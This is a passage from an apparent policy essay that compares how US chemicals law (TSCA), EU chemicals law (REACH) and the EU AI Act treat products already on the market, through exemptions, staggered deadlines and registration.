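# What Chemical Registration Phase-Ins Teach About AI Systems Already on the Market

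## Why new safety laws treat existing products differently

Chemical registration requires companies to give a regulator information about a substance as a condition of making or selling it. When the European Union adopted its present system in 2006, companies were already selling tens of thousands of substances. The United States faced a similar situation in 1976, when it passed its main law on industrial chemicals. Legislators in both places had to decide how to treat chemicals already in use, and they chose differently. The EU has since had to make the same decision for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the systems and models its AI Act covers were on the market before the Act's duties began.

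An *existing product* is a chemical, AI system or AI model already on the market when a new law's duties begin. The *cut-off date* separates existing products from new ones. Lawmakers can exempt existing products, which lawyers call *grandfathering*. The exemption may be permanent, or it may end on a fixed day (a *sunset date*) or when the maker alters the product in a specified way (a *change trigger*). Lawmakers can also use a *phase-in*, which brings existing products under the full duties in stages, each with its own deadline. Or they can apply the duties to existing and new products from the same day.

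US chemicals law began by exempting existing chemicals, while EU chemicals law began by phasing in requirements for them. The EU's AI Act uses both approaches, but it also bans certain practices, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, regardless of a system's age. Providers of generative AI already on sale before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to start marking its output as artificial. Most older high-risk systems are exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly.

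### The case for leniency and the objection to it

Companies that lawfully launched a product relied on the rules in force at the time, and so did their customers. Recital 177, in the preamble to the AI Act, justifies the lenient treatment of older high-risk systems on the grounds that operators need legal certainty and time to adapt, and that users need to be able to keep using the systems. For example, a hospital that has organised its emergency department around a triage program cannot easily stop using it overnight.

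Retrofitting also costs money. *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black, 2005) reports an estimate by Charles Auer, then head of the toxics office at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that the data the agency wanted on a new chemical would cost about $250,000. About 62,000 chemicals were on sale when the US law began. Testing them all at that price would have cost about $15.5 billion, though this figure is crude because companies must already have had data on some of them. But Auer was arguing about new chemicals. He thought that making a company pay for tests before it knew whether anyone would buy the product would hold back innovation. A company that has sold a product for years already knows that people buy it, so this argument for leniency is weaker for existing products.

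Another reason is the regulator's workload. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) estimates in *Pre-registration* that around 30,000 substances are on the European market in quantities above one tonne, and calls registering all of them at once "a huge task for all involved". AI regulators could face a similar task. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, held more than 120,000 models when they wrote the paper. If even a small share had to register, they argue, officials would be more likely to overlook errors in individual filings and to miss the filings that mattered most.

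Most recently, the EU has relied on the lack of standards, the technical documents that tell companies how to meet a legal requirement, such as how to test a system's accuracy. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late standards and the late establishment of national authorities, which together threatened to raise costs. But missing standards hamper makers of new systems just as much as makers of old ones, so they are a reason to delay the duties for everyone rather than to spare existing products in particular.

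Most of these reasons weaken with time, as standards become available, agencies hire staff, and companies earn back what they invested under the old rules. These reasons therefore support a delay much better than a permanent exemption.

A simple objection to all of them is that people are mostly exposed to what is already in use. By 2005, nearly three decades after the US law passed, companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals for review, roughly half the number that the law had grandfathered. The number of chemicals is a poor measure of exposure, since companies may make far more of one chemical than another. The EPA therefore used production volume as a proxy for exposure, and in 1998 began a voluntary programme on some 2,800 chemicals that companies were making or importing in quantities above a million pounds a year as of 1990.

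The history of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" found in raincoats and food packaging, shows why the objection is serious. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Public science took decades to catch up, and by then the chemicals were in water supplies and people's blood. A review limited to new chemicals would not have covered the PFAS already on sale.

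### The three laws

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial chemicals in the United States, such as solvents and the ingredients of paints, fuels and plastics. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical, and EPA staff assess the risk. Under the original Act, the notice did not have to include toxicity data, so staff often judged a chemical by comparing it with similar ones. The work of assessing existing chemicals also fell to the agency. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, put the number of existing chemicals at more than 62,000 and observe that the Act contained no mandate to achieve its own goals. Congress substantially amended the Act in 2016. The central test is whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". How sure the EPA must be before it clears a new chemical is still in dispute, as Engler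 (2026) told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D.*

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, requires companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). *Registration* is a condition of access to the market. The company must submit a *dossier* of prescribed information, including data on the substance's hazards, uses and exposure. A firm that imports twenty tonnes of paint solvent a year, for example, must include test results on whether the solvent is toxic and a description of what people use it for. ECHA and the member states then evaluate the dossiers. They can also require special authorisation for substances of high concern, and the EU can restrict a chemical outright. The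 slogan is "no data, no market", although the environmental law group ClientEarth argues in *No data, no market* (2023) that practice has fallen well short of it. REACH gave existing substances staggered registration deadlines, the last in May 2018.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with full effect due by August 2028. It mainly binds providers, the companies that develop AI systems or models and bring them to the EU market, wherever they are based. It also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

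How much a provider must do depends on the product. The Act's main safety duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*. Some of these are components of goods already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, and others are used for sensitive decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many kinds of task and be built into many different systems, and separate duties apply to it. The language model behind a chatbot is an example, since it can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write code.

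National market surveillance authorities check most AI systems, and some high-risk systems also need an assessment by a designated body before sale. The Commission supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, its AI Office also supervises AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the model they are built on.

Whether a product is old or new under the AI Act depends on when it was placed on the market. Article 3 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, defines *placing on the market* as first making a system or model available in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services, integration into an app and access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) as ways of placing a model on the market. A translation app is placed on the market on the day people in the EU can first download it,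 and later downloads do not count as new placings.

### Listed, submitted, examined

People use the word "registered" loosely for three quite different states of knowledge on the regulator's side.

A product is *listed* when the regulator's records contain its name and, usually, the name of the company behind it. EU companies listed their existing chemicals in 2008 by pre-registering them, which qualified them for the later registration deadlines. The AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems that is free to use and searchable by keyword. Officials can use a listing to find out whom to contact, but it need not include any safety information.

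A company has *submitted data* when it has handed over the dossier or its equivalent. ECHA publishes factsheets that combine the non-confidential information from all the dossiers on a registered substance. This information is what the companies filed, and ECHA does not endorse it by publishing it.

The AI Act lets providers list some systems while submitting very little information. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area may conclude that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must still enter the system in the database, though the European Union's Omnibus has shortened the entry, and must document its reasons. It needs to share that written assessment only if a national authority asks for it.

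Data have been *examined* only when someone at the regulator has looked at them. Under REACH, the basic examination is the *compliance check*, in which ECHA establishes whether a dossier contains the data the law requires. If data are missing, ECHA can issue a decision that sets a deadline for supplying them. ECHA's standard wording gives the company three months to appeal and warns that if the company does not supply the data on time, ECHA will notify the enforcement authorities in the company's member state. The gap may therefore remain for some time after the examination, because ECHA identifies it but national authorities have to enforce the decision.

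A legal duty to report does not ensure compliance or enforcement. Guha and colleagues give the example of clinical trials in the United States, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. A study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues think developers' claims about AI may be even harder to verify, because some can only be checked through an in-depth audit, and a regulator may lack both the authority and the staff to carry one out.

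### Earlier comparisons of chemicals law and AI rules

There are few comparisons between the two fields, and most are brief. An early one is a blog post by the data specialist Leigh Dodds (2020), *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which he presents as a thought experiment. Dodds was struck by how REACH makes companies that register the same substance share test data and costs, partly to spare laboratory animals. He suggested that for well-defined applications such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, companies could register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and pool data, perhaps through a trust. He added that the scheme suits applications with similar data needs, and that there may not be many of those. The post does not cover systems already in use.

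*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the most developed proposal to cite REACH, proposes that governments keep national registries of the most capable models. It discusses REACH in one paragraph, alongside registries for drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Unlike REACH, which brought in existing chemicals by stages, the proposed registry would leave out existing models from the start. Its threshold for entry would be low enough to catch the next generation of models "but above the current generation", meaning those deployed before the report appeared.

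Other writers have drawn different lessons from chemistry. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard likened machine learning to asbestos, in a remark that the Berkman Klein Center quoted in *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?* (2019). He said that it is everywhere though nobody chose to install it, and that by the time its bad effects appear, it may be too late to get it all out. His metaphor expresses the exposure objection but doesn't address legal design. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Orben and Matias discuss how slowly researchers produce evidence about products that already reach millions. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they commend "Green Chemistry", in which an independent body keeps lists of chemicals ranked by potential harm, giving companies a reason to develop safer ones.

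The fullest treatment is the 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* It is about measurement, specifically how US agencies came to separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of what to do about it, and what AI policy could learn from that. The essay also describes the limits of the analogy. The set of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor adjustment can change how safe one is. Restricting a system that produces text or images also raises free-expression questions that restricting a solvent does not.

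Legal scholars looking for precedents have often turned to fields other than chemicals. Guha and colleagues draw on medical devices and clinical trials when they discuss registration, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) goes back to the Industrial Revolution. None of the comparisons between AI and chemicals described here examines the two fields' transition rules together. Any lesson about existing products drawn from chemicals and applied to AI is therefore an inference from the laws and their results, with no established literature to support it.

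## Exempting existing chemicals until the regulator proves a risk

TSCA gave the EPA power to regulate nearly every industrial chemical in the country, old or new, including the power to ban them. Yet most of the chemicals on sale when the Act passed stayed on sale for the next forty years without the agency assessing them, largely because the EPA had to make certain findings before it could require a company to test a chemical.

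### How the 1976 Act worked

The EPA began by compiling an inventory of the roughly 62,000 chemicals in commerce, and the chemicals on it counted as "existing". A company that made a listed chemical could keep making it and had no duty to test it.

A company did have to tell the EPA immediately if it obtained information suggesting that its chemical posed a substantial risk. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that companies generally did not have to submit results showing that a chemical was not toxic. A company that ran no tests had nothing to report, so the rule is unlikely to have encouraged testing.

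The exempt group also kept growing. Once a company began making a new chemical, the EPA added it to the inventory, and from then on it counted as existing. About 20,000 chemicals had joined the list this way by 2005. The EPA had reviewed these before production started, but it relied on the companies' estimates of production and use. Companies did not have to correct those estimates later unless the EPA had issued a rule on significant new uses of the chemical. A substance that the agency had reviewed as a minor ingredient could therefore become a mass-market product without another review.

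The Act set no timetable or method for reviewing existing chemicals. If the EPA wanted a company to run tests, it had to write a regulation, known as a test rule. To justify one, it had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The EPA then published a proposal, considered comments and issued the final rule. EPA officials told GAO that finishing a rule took two to ten years. In 1994 they had estimated that issuing one cost between $68,500 and $234,000.

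### Needing data to ask for data

Suppose EPA staff suspected that a solvent damaged the liver. To order a liver study, they could try to show that the solvent might present an unreasonable risk, but the best evidence of that would have been a liver study. John Stephenson, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that the Act made the EPA demonstrate a need for toxicity data instead of making companies demonstrate that their chemicals were safe (Stephenson, 2009, *Chemical Regulation*).

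The EPA could still require testing without toxicity data on the chemical itself. "May present" is a weaker test than "presents", and staff could argue from the known toxicity of similar chemicals. They could also rely on production volume and exposure, which required no evidence of toxicity. But then they needed exposure data, which for human exposure meant knowing how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, whether they inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, how much they took in and for how long. The EPA had little of this information and could not practically measure it for thousands of chemicals, so it mostly relied on estimates, and a company could challenge the resulting rule in court.

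In 1998 the EPA reviewed the public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies had made or imported in quantities above a million pounds in 1990. It looked for six basic kinds of data that governments had agreed were necessary for a first screening. Only about 7% of the chemicals had all six, and 43%, or more than 1,200 chemicals, had none. Companies may have held more data in their files, but the EPA could not use studies it hadn't seen to assess these chemicals.

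Industry representatives responded to GAO that another part of the Act already let the EPA demand any test and exposure data companies had, which the agency could then use to justify a test rule. Officials replied that issuing two rules in succession was slow, costly and inefficient, since the first alone could take months or years. The first rule would also yield little if the company had never done the relevant study. Rules that require companies to report information can also be delayed. Borst (2026) reports in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* that the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt in August 2026 to stop another delay to the EPA's reporting rule for PFAS.

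### Three decades of results

By the mid-2000s, the EPA had made very little use of its powers over existing chemicals. The totals below come from GAO's 2005 report and from *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), which was testimony to a Senate committee.

| EPA action on existing chemicals | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| Internal review | about 1,200 (2% of the original 62,000) |
| Test rule | 185 |
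| Enforceable testing agreement with companies | about 60 |
| Notice required before significant new uses | 173 |
| Ban or restriction | 5 chemicals or groups |

The five were PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols, dioxin waste, asbestos, and hexavalent chromium in cooling towers. The agency hardly chose to regulate PCBs, because Congress had ordered their phase-out in the Act.

The testing agreements show why the early years went so slowly. In 1979 the EPA began negotiating voluntary testing with companies to avoid writing rules. In 1984 a federal court in New York held that this was unlawful for chemicals that an expert committee had designated for testing. The court reasoned that by negotiating, the EPA had shown that it thought more data was necessary, so it had to start making a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. The agency introduced a more formal kind of agreement in 1986.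 Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, much sooner than under a rule, but only companies willing to negotiate took part, and the EPA's own lawyers conceded that its authority to use them was "not free from doubt". Two decades later the agreements covered only about 60 chemicals.

The EPA acted far more often on new chemicals, even though it had little data on them either. By 2005 it had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or about one in nine. The restrictions and new-use notices in the table cover at most about one in 350 of the existing chemicals on the original list. The EPA was applying the same Act to both groups, and the main difference was what happened when data were missing. It could restrict a new chemical until the company supplied enough information. An existing chemical stayed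 on sale in the meantime, so missing data delayed the EPA but not the company.

This comparison is rough. In over 1,600 of the new-chemical cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after the EPA had signalled that it planned controls. A company loses much less by withdrawing a product that has no customers yet. Ordering better workplace practice is also a much smaller step than banning a product that whole industries rely on. Even so, a thirty- or fortyfold difference is too large for these factors alone to explain.

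### Voluntary testing and the case that most chemicals were harmless

The EPA set up its 1998 voluntary programme, the High Production Volume Challenge, with the help of industry and environmental groups. Companies "sponsored" chemicals from a list of about 2,800 and agreed to provide a basic set of data on each. They could collect existing studies, predict a chemical's properties with models, or run new tests. By the EPA's count, companies had sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals by 2007, over ten times as many as the agency had covered with compulsory test rules since 1976.

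But companies in the programme chose which chemicals to sponsor, and in 2009 more than 200 on the original list still had no sponsor. EPA officials told GAO that when companies would not volunteer, compulsory testing was the only practical way to get the data. The EPA also had no mechanism for adding chemicals whose volumes rose after 1990. Eight years into the programme, it had still not adopted a method for deciding which chemicals to examine first. And if the data pointed to a danger, the EPA would still have to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical.

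A more basic defence is that most of the 62,000 chemicals never needed attention. The EPA's handling of new chemicals offers some support. In 2006 only about 20% of new-chemical notices went on to a full review, because staff screened out the rest as low in hazard or exposure. If existing chemicals were similar, a large majority would also have passed a quick screening. The EPA had also formally decided not to require tests on about 250 chemicals, in some cases because it had obtained the data in other ways.

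Many chemicals on the inventory were not in production, as the EPA confirmed in 2019, so "fewer than 200 out of 62,000" makes the record look somewhat worse than it was. But the screening results for new chemicals are weak evidence about the most heavily used existing ones, because a new chemical usually starts at low volume and nobody had validated the EPA's screening models for regulatory use. The 1998 study is a fairer measure because it covered only chemicals in large-scale production. It found that 43% of them had no basic public data.

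### The asbestos ruling

For asbestos, by contrast, the EPA had plenty of evidence. It began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies of the health risks and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban.

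The Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would adequately protect people, and to support its rules with "substantial evidence". The court held that the agency had done neither. The court said the EPA should have started with the mildest option, perhaps a warning label, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter option only if the milder one was inadequate. The EPA had not calculated the risks that would remain under intermediate measures, because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. The court particularly criticized the ban on products that had no substitute.

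This standard was very hard to meet because a regulator that wanted a ban also had to analyse every lesser measure, for a substance with hundreds of uses. EPA officials told GAO that the costs of regulating a chemical are usually easier to document than the benefits, which put the agency at a disadvantage when it had to compare the two. By 2009, the EPA had completed no new bans or restrictions on existing chemicals since the ruling.

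The Act was already failing before the ruling. In the preceding fifteen years, the EPA had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals and ordered few tests. The court's decision concerned the last step in the process, at which the EPA restricts a chemical it has already studied. The agency never reached that step with most existing chemicals because it did not have the data.

### The same exemption in Europe

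The EU's system before REACH helps to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of the standard of proof. It also treated chemicals differently according to when they reached the market. Its inventory listed just over 100,000 substances that companies had marketed between January 1971 and September 1981. Any substance introduced later counted as new, and its maker had to notify the authorities and supply test data, even at volumes as low as ten kilograms a year. This was stricter than the American rule for new chemicals, which required no testing. Makers of existing substances had no equivalent duty.

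In a 2001 white paper, the European Commission estimated that existing substances made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market. Companies had introduced only about 2,700 new substances in twenty years. The strict rules for new substances therefore applied to less than 1% of the volume sold.

The EU had tried to deal with this in 1993 by adopting a regulation on existing substances. Companies had to hand over the data they already had on substances they produced in larger volumes. The authorities used the data to draw up priority lists, and a member state then assessed the risks of each listed substance. The four lists published between 1994 and 2000 contained 141 substances in total. As in the United States, government staff had to do the assessments, and they could cover only a tiny fraction of the inventory.

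The EU largely banned asbestos, as Stephenson told Congress in 2009. Its regulators did not have to satisfy the Fifth Circuit or prove that a restriction was the least burdensome one available. But the EU knew little more than the United States did about most of its existing chemicals. This suggests that the exemption, together with the burden it put on officials, was enough to keep governments ignorant about most chemicals. The American standard of proof also made it hard for the EPA to act even on the dangers it understood. The inference is limited because the two systems differed in other ways too, including how companies could challenge rules in court.

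The exemption might have done less damage if the EPA could have ended it easily. GAO recommended that Congress consider letting the agency require test data once a chemical's production reached a substantial volume. Existing chemicals would still have been exempt at first, but the most heavily used ones would have lost the exemption automatically, without the EPA first having to make a case about risk. The EU went further in 2006 with REACH, which made companies responsible for supplying data on existing chemicals.

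### The 2016 repair

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in June 2016, by 403 votes to 12 in the House and a voice vote in the Senate. The amendments dealt with both problems. The EPA could now order a company to run tests without a full rulemaking, and if the agency needed the data for an assessment, it no longer had to find a risk first. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, though the agency still had to support its rules with substantial evidence.

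Companies first had to report which chemicals on the inventory they had made or imported in the previous ten years, and the EPA classed the rest as inactive. When it published the results in 2019, only about 40,700 of some 86,000 chemicals, or 47%, were active. A company must notify the EPA before bringing back an inactive chemical, but it does not have to submit safety data. The EPA therefore learned from the reset which chemicals needed its attention, but nothing about their risks.

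The EPA must then sort active chemicals into high and low priority. It has three years, or three and a half with an extension, to evaluate whether a high-priority chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the EPA must propose restrictions within a year and finish the rule within two, although it can extend these deadlines by up to two years in total. Under the original Act, by contrast, the EPA could leave an existing chemical alone indefinitely.

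The agency has missed many of the deadlines. It started with ten chemicals in December 2016, and those evaluations were due by June 2020, including extensions. That month it published the first, on the solvent methylene chloride, and it finished the last in January 2021. It began work on twenty high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and had not completed any of those evaluations by June 2023, when the extended deadline ran out.

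Even so, the amendments sped up restrictions. By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final rules restricting five of the first ten chemicals: methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene, carbon tetrachloride and one form of asbestos. It had restricted as many chemicals in eight years as in the previous forty.

The pace is still slow compared with the size of the inventory. The law requires the EPA to have at least twenty high-priority evaluations under way at any time. If each takes three years, that minimum works out to about seven a year, while the inventory has more than 40,000 active chemicals. Many of them will never need a full evaluation, but because the EPA can examine so few, its choice of which to examine matters a great deal.

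The agency is also short of staff. JD Supra's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* reports that Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office until 2025, warned senators at a hearing on changes to the Act that recent staff losses could make it harder to meet existing deadlines while taking on new duties. The agency is also behind on new chemicals. In *The Foundation Is Set* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counts more than 444 new chemicals waiting for review, about 92% of them past the 90-day deadline.

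### The methylene chloride ruling

On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down one of the five rules. It covered methylene chloride, a solvent that companies use to strip paint and make other chemicals. In 2020 the EPA had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses it examined (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The 2024 rule banned 40 of those uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including a limit on workers' exposure of 2 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. The existing limit, set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), was 25.

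*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) describes the court's main objections. The EPA had made a single finding of unreasonable risk for the chemical as a whole, but the court held that it had to make one for each use. The agency had also assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, which the court found unsupported by the evidence and inconsistent with OSHA's standards. The Act allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to remove an unreasonable risk, and the court thought the EPA had gone further than it had justified. The court sent both the rule and the risk finding back to the agency, and rejected a call for stricter regulation from the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

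So the court that rejected the asbestos ban in 1991 rejected another major restriction 35 years later, after Congress had removed the requirement on which much of the first ruling rested. Bergeson (2026) stresses in *The East Fork Decision* that "substantial evidence" is a more demanding test than the one courts apply under the general law on federal agencies. She is a partner at a law firm that advises chemical companies, but environmental lawyers could draw the same lesson, since the EPA had the data and a legal duty to act and its rule still failed in court.

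The new ruling is less of an obstacle than the old one. The court objected to the EPA's reasoning, which the agency could in principle correct by assessing each use separately and gathering evidence on how workers protect themselves. Congress has not restored the duty to compare every milder option. But separate findings for dozens of uses take time, and in the meantime the solvent stays on the market and its makers and users do not have to comply with the 2024 restrictions.

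### Proposals before Congress

House and Senate Republicans proposed changes to TSCA in early 2026, and the House draft would affect existing chemicals more. The EPA now evaluates a chemical's intended, known and reasonably foreseeable uses. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would limit foreseeable uses to those "more likely than not" to occur. The evaluation could then leave out a dangerous misuse that was plausible but happened only occasionally. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that members split along party lines when they debated the draft in January.

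The Senate draft focuses on new chemicals and would let the EPA charge companies fees for another twenty years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*). A third proposal, Senator Pete Ricketts's Sound Science Act, would bar the EPA from assuming that employers break other federal laws, such as workplace safety rules. This would put something close to the court's view on protective equipment into law.

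The industry wants to improve the 2016 law without replacing it. The American Chemistry Council argues that the problems come from how the EPA has carried out the amendments. It says Congress should fix them through legislation because a later administration could reverse changes the agency makes on its own.

None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. As the midterm elections approached, Congress put off amending TSCA and extended the EPA's fee authority only until 11 December (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). The fees pay for about a quarter of the programme. Democrats then won both chambers, which they will control from January. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees, because they raise revenue, but is unlikely to make more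 substantive changes to TSCA.

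## Staggered registration under REACH

REACH, which entered into force on 1 June 2007, made companies responsible for the data that European officials had not managed to collect, and gave them up to eleven years to provide it. A company that made or imported at least a tonne a year of an existing substance had to register it by one of three deadlines, the last on 31 May 2018. It could keep selling the substance in the meantime if it had pre-registered it with ECHA in 2008.

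### Which substances qualified

Existing substances are "phase-in substances" under REACH. Its legal text, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), sets out three ways to qualify. The main one was to appear on the inventory of substances that companies had marketed before September 1981. A substance also qualified if a company had made it in the EU during the 15 years before REACH without marketing it. Many of these were intermediates, which factories make only to turn into other substances. The third group consisted of substances that older law had treated as polymers but REACH did not. Polymers themselves, which include most plastics, need no registration, although companies may have to register the chemicals used to make them.

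Phase-in status depended on the chemical, regardless of who sold it. A firm that first imported a listed solvent in 2011 could still use the later deadlines if it pre-registered within six months of reaching one tonne a year and at least a year before its deadline. Such a firm had never relied on the old rules, so the main argument for leniency did not apply to it. But requiring newcomers to register at once would have protected established sellers from competition for years.

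For a new substance, a company had to register before it started production.

### Pre-registration

Companies could pre-register between 1 June and 1 December 2008. To pre-register, a company sent ECHA the substance's name and identifying numbers, its own contact details, its tonnage band and the deadline it expected to meet. It paid no fee and supplied no safety data. According to a press memo from ECHA (2008), a company that missed the date had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier.

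This penalty followed from Article 5, the source of the slogan "no data, no market", which forbids companies to make or sell a substance in the EU without any registration REACH requires. Pre-registration suspended the ban for a company until its deadline. After that, the ban applied even if officials had not shown that the substance was dangerous. At least on paper, a company with missing data could no longer make or sell the substance, whereas under the original TSCA missing data had delayed only the EPA.

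ECHA received far more pre-registrations than forecast. According to its *General Report of the European Chemicals Agency 2008* (2009), the Commission had estimated about 130,000 when drafting the law, and by 2008 the forecast had risen to between 180,000 and 200,000. That forecast assumed 30,000 substances with an average of five manufacturers or importers each (Annys, *REACH implementation status report*, 2008). ECHA received more than 2.75 million pre-registrations from 65,000 companies, covering 146,014 substances. Almost half arrived in the last two weeks.

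ECHA gave two main reasons for the high number of pre-registrations in *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008). Several companies had submitted every existing substance, and many firms in the same supply chain had each pre-registered the same substance as a precaution. In September 2008, ECHA (2008) had already announced that it would leave two companies' submissions, each covering the entire inventory, off its interim list. It also capped bulk files at 10,000 substances unless a company got prior approval. Chemistry World's *Flood of pre-registrations expected for 1 December deadline* (2008) added that companies were unsure which chemicals they had to register, and that forecasters had underestimated imports. Staff who screened the list also had to remove entries that were not chemicals, such as "shoes", according to ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances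 published*.

Pre-registering a substance cost almost nothing, and not doing so could interrupt sales, so it made sense for companies to list anything they might want to sell. But this made the list a poor guide to what was on the market. About 25,000 companies said they intended to register by the first deadline, naming some 50,000 substances between them, but by then companies had registered fewer than 3,500 existing substances. The EPA later reset its inventory by asking companies about past production, which probably gave it a more realistic list than ECHA got by asking about plans.

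### The sorting rule

Under Article 23 of the regulation, a company's deadline depended on how much of the substance it handled each year and whether EU law already classified the substance as having certain serious hazards.

| Last day to register | Tonnes a year, per company | Hazardous substances due on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 or more | Carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins from 1 tonne; substances very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects, from 100 tonnes |
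| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 | No separate rule |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 | No separate rule |

Mutagens damage genetic material, and reproductive toxins harm fertility or the unborn child. The early date applied only to substances in the two strongest categories of evidence for these effects or for cancer, so a suspected carcinogen did not qualify on that basis. A company that reached a threshold in any one year after June 2007 fell into the higher group, but if it had handled the substance for at least three consecutive years, it used its average tonnage over the previous three. A company that imported 80, 80 and then 110 tonnes in successive years would have averaged 90 and stayed in the 2018 group.

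Tonnage also determined how much data a dossier had to contain, with requirements rising at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, the company had to write a chemical safety report assessing the substance's hazards and, if it was dangerous, people's exposure to it.

Volume is a convenient stand-in for exposure, and the EPA had also used it in its 1998 programme. A manufacturer can read its yearly output from its accounts, but to measure exposure it would have to find out what its customers, and their customers, do with the substance. If REACH had set deadlines by measured exposure, companies would have needed much of the missing information just to find out when it was due.

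Volume is a poor guide to exposure when a chemical's use matters more than its quantity. A factory may make 5,000 tonnes of an intermediate and use it all up in sealed equipment on the same site, where hardly anyone comes into contact with it, while five tonnes of a perfume ingredient can end up on the skin of millions of people. Registration was due in 2010 for the intermediate and in 2018 for the perfume ingredient. REACH partly allowed for this by letting companies file a lighter dossier for intermediates under strict containment, but it did not change the deadline. Yearly tonnage can also understate exposure to chemicals that last a long time and build up in water and blood, as PFAS do.

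The thresholds applied to each company separately, so a substance with many small suppliers could be widely used and still not be due for registration until the last deadline. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 120 registrations for one lavender extract in the band from 1 to 100 tonnes. Together, those companies must have handled at least 120 tonnes a year. A single importer of that amount would have been in the 2013 group. The problem was smaller when one supplier was large, because that company had to register early and its data then covered the substance for everyone.

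A more serious weakness was that the hazard rule worked only for substances whose dangers were already established. An untested carcinogen had no classification, so a firm importing 20 tonnes of it had until 2018 to register. The EPA had a similar difficulty under the original TSCA, but the consequences were milder in Europe, because firms handling a chemical with unknown dangers still had to supply data, only later.

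### Sharing data and dividing the cost

Companies that had pre-registered the same substance joined a "substance information exchange forum". Its members had to pool their existing studies, agree on how to classify the substance, and arrange any missing tests. Before starting a test, a member had to ask whether anyone in the forum already had the result. If a study on vertebrate animals existed, a member who needed it had to request it rather than repeat it. Requesting other kinds of study was optional.

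The owner of a study had a month to prove what it had cost. The members then had to divide that cost fairly and transparently, or equally if they couldn't agree. Suppose a study cost €90,000 and three companies needed it. Under an equal split, each would pay €30,000, whether it sold 15 tonnes a year or 900. A company did not have to pay for studies that its own tonnage band did not require, so the 15-tonne firm would not share the cost of the more expensive tests. If a study did not exist, one member carried it out for the rest, and ECHA could choose which one if they failed to agree.

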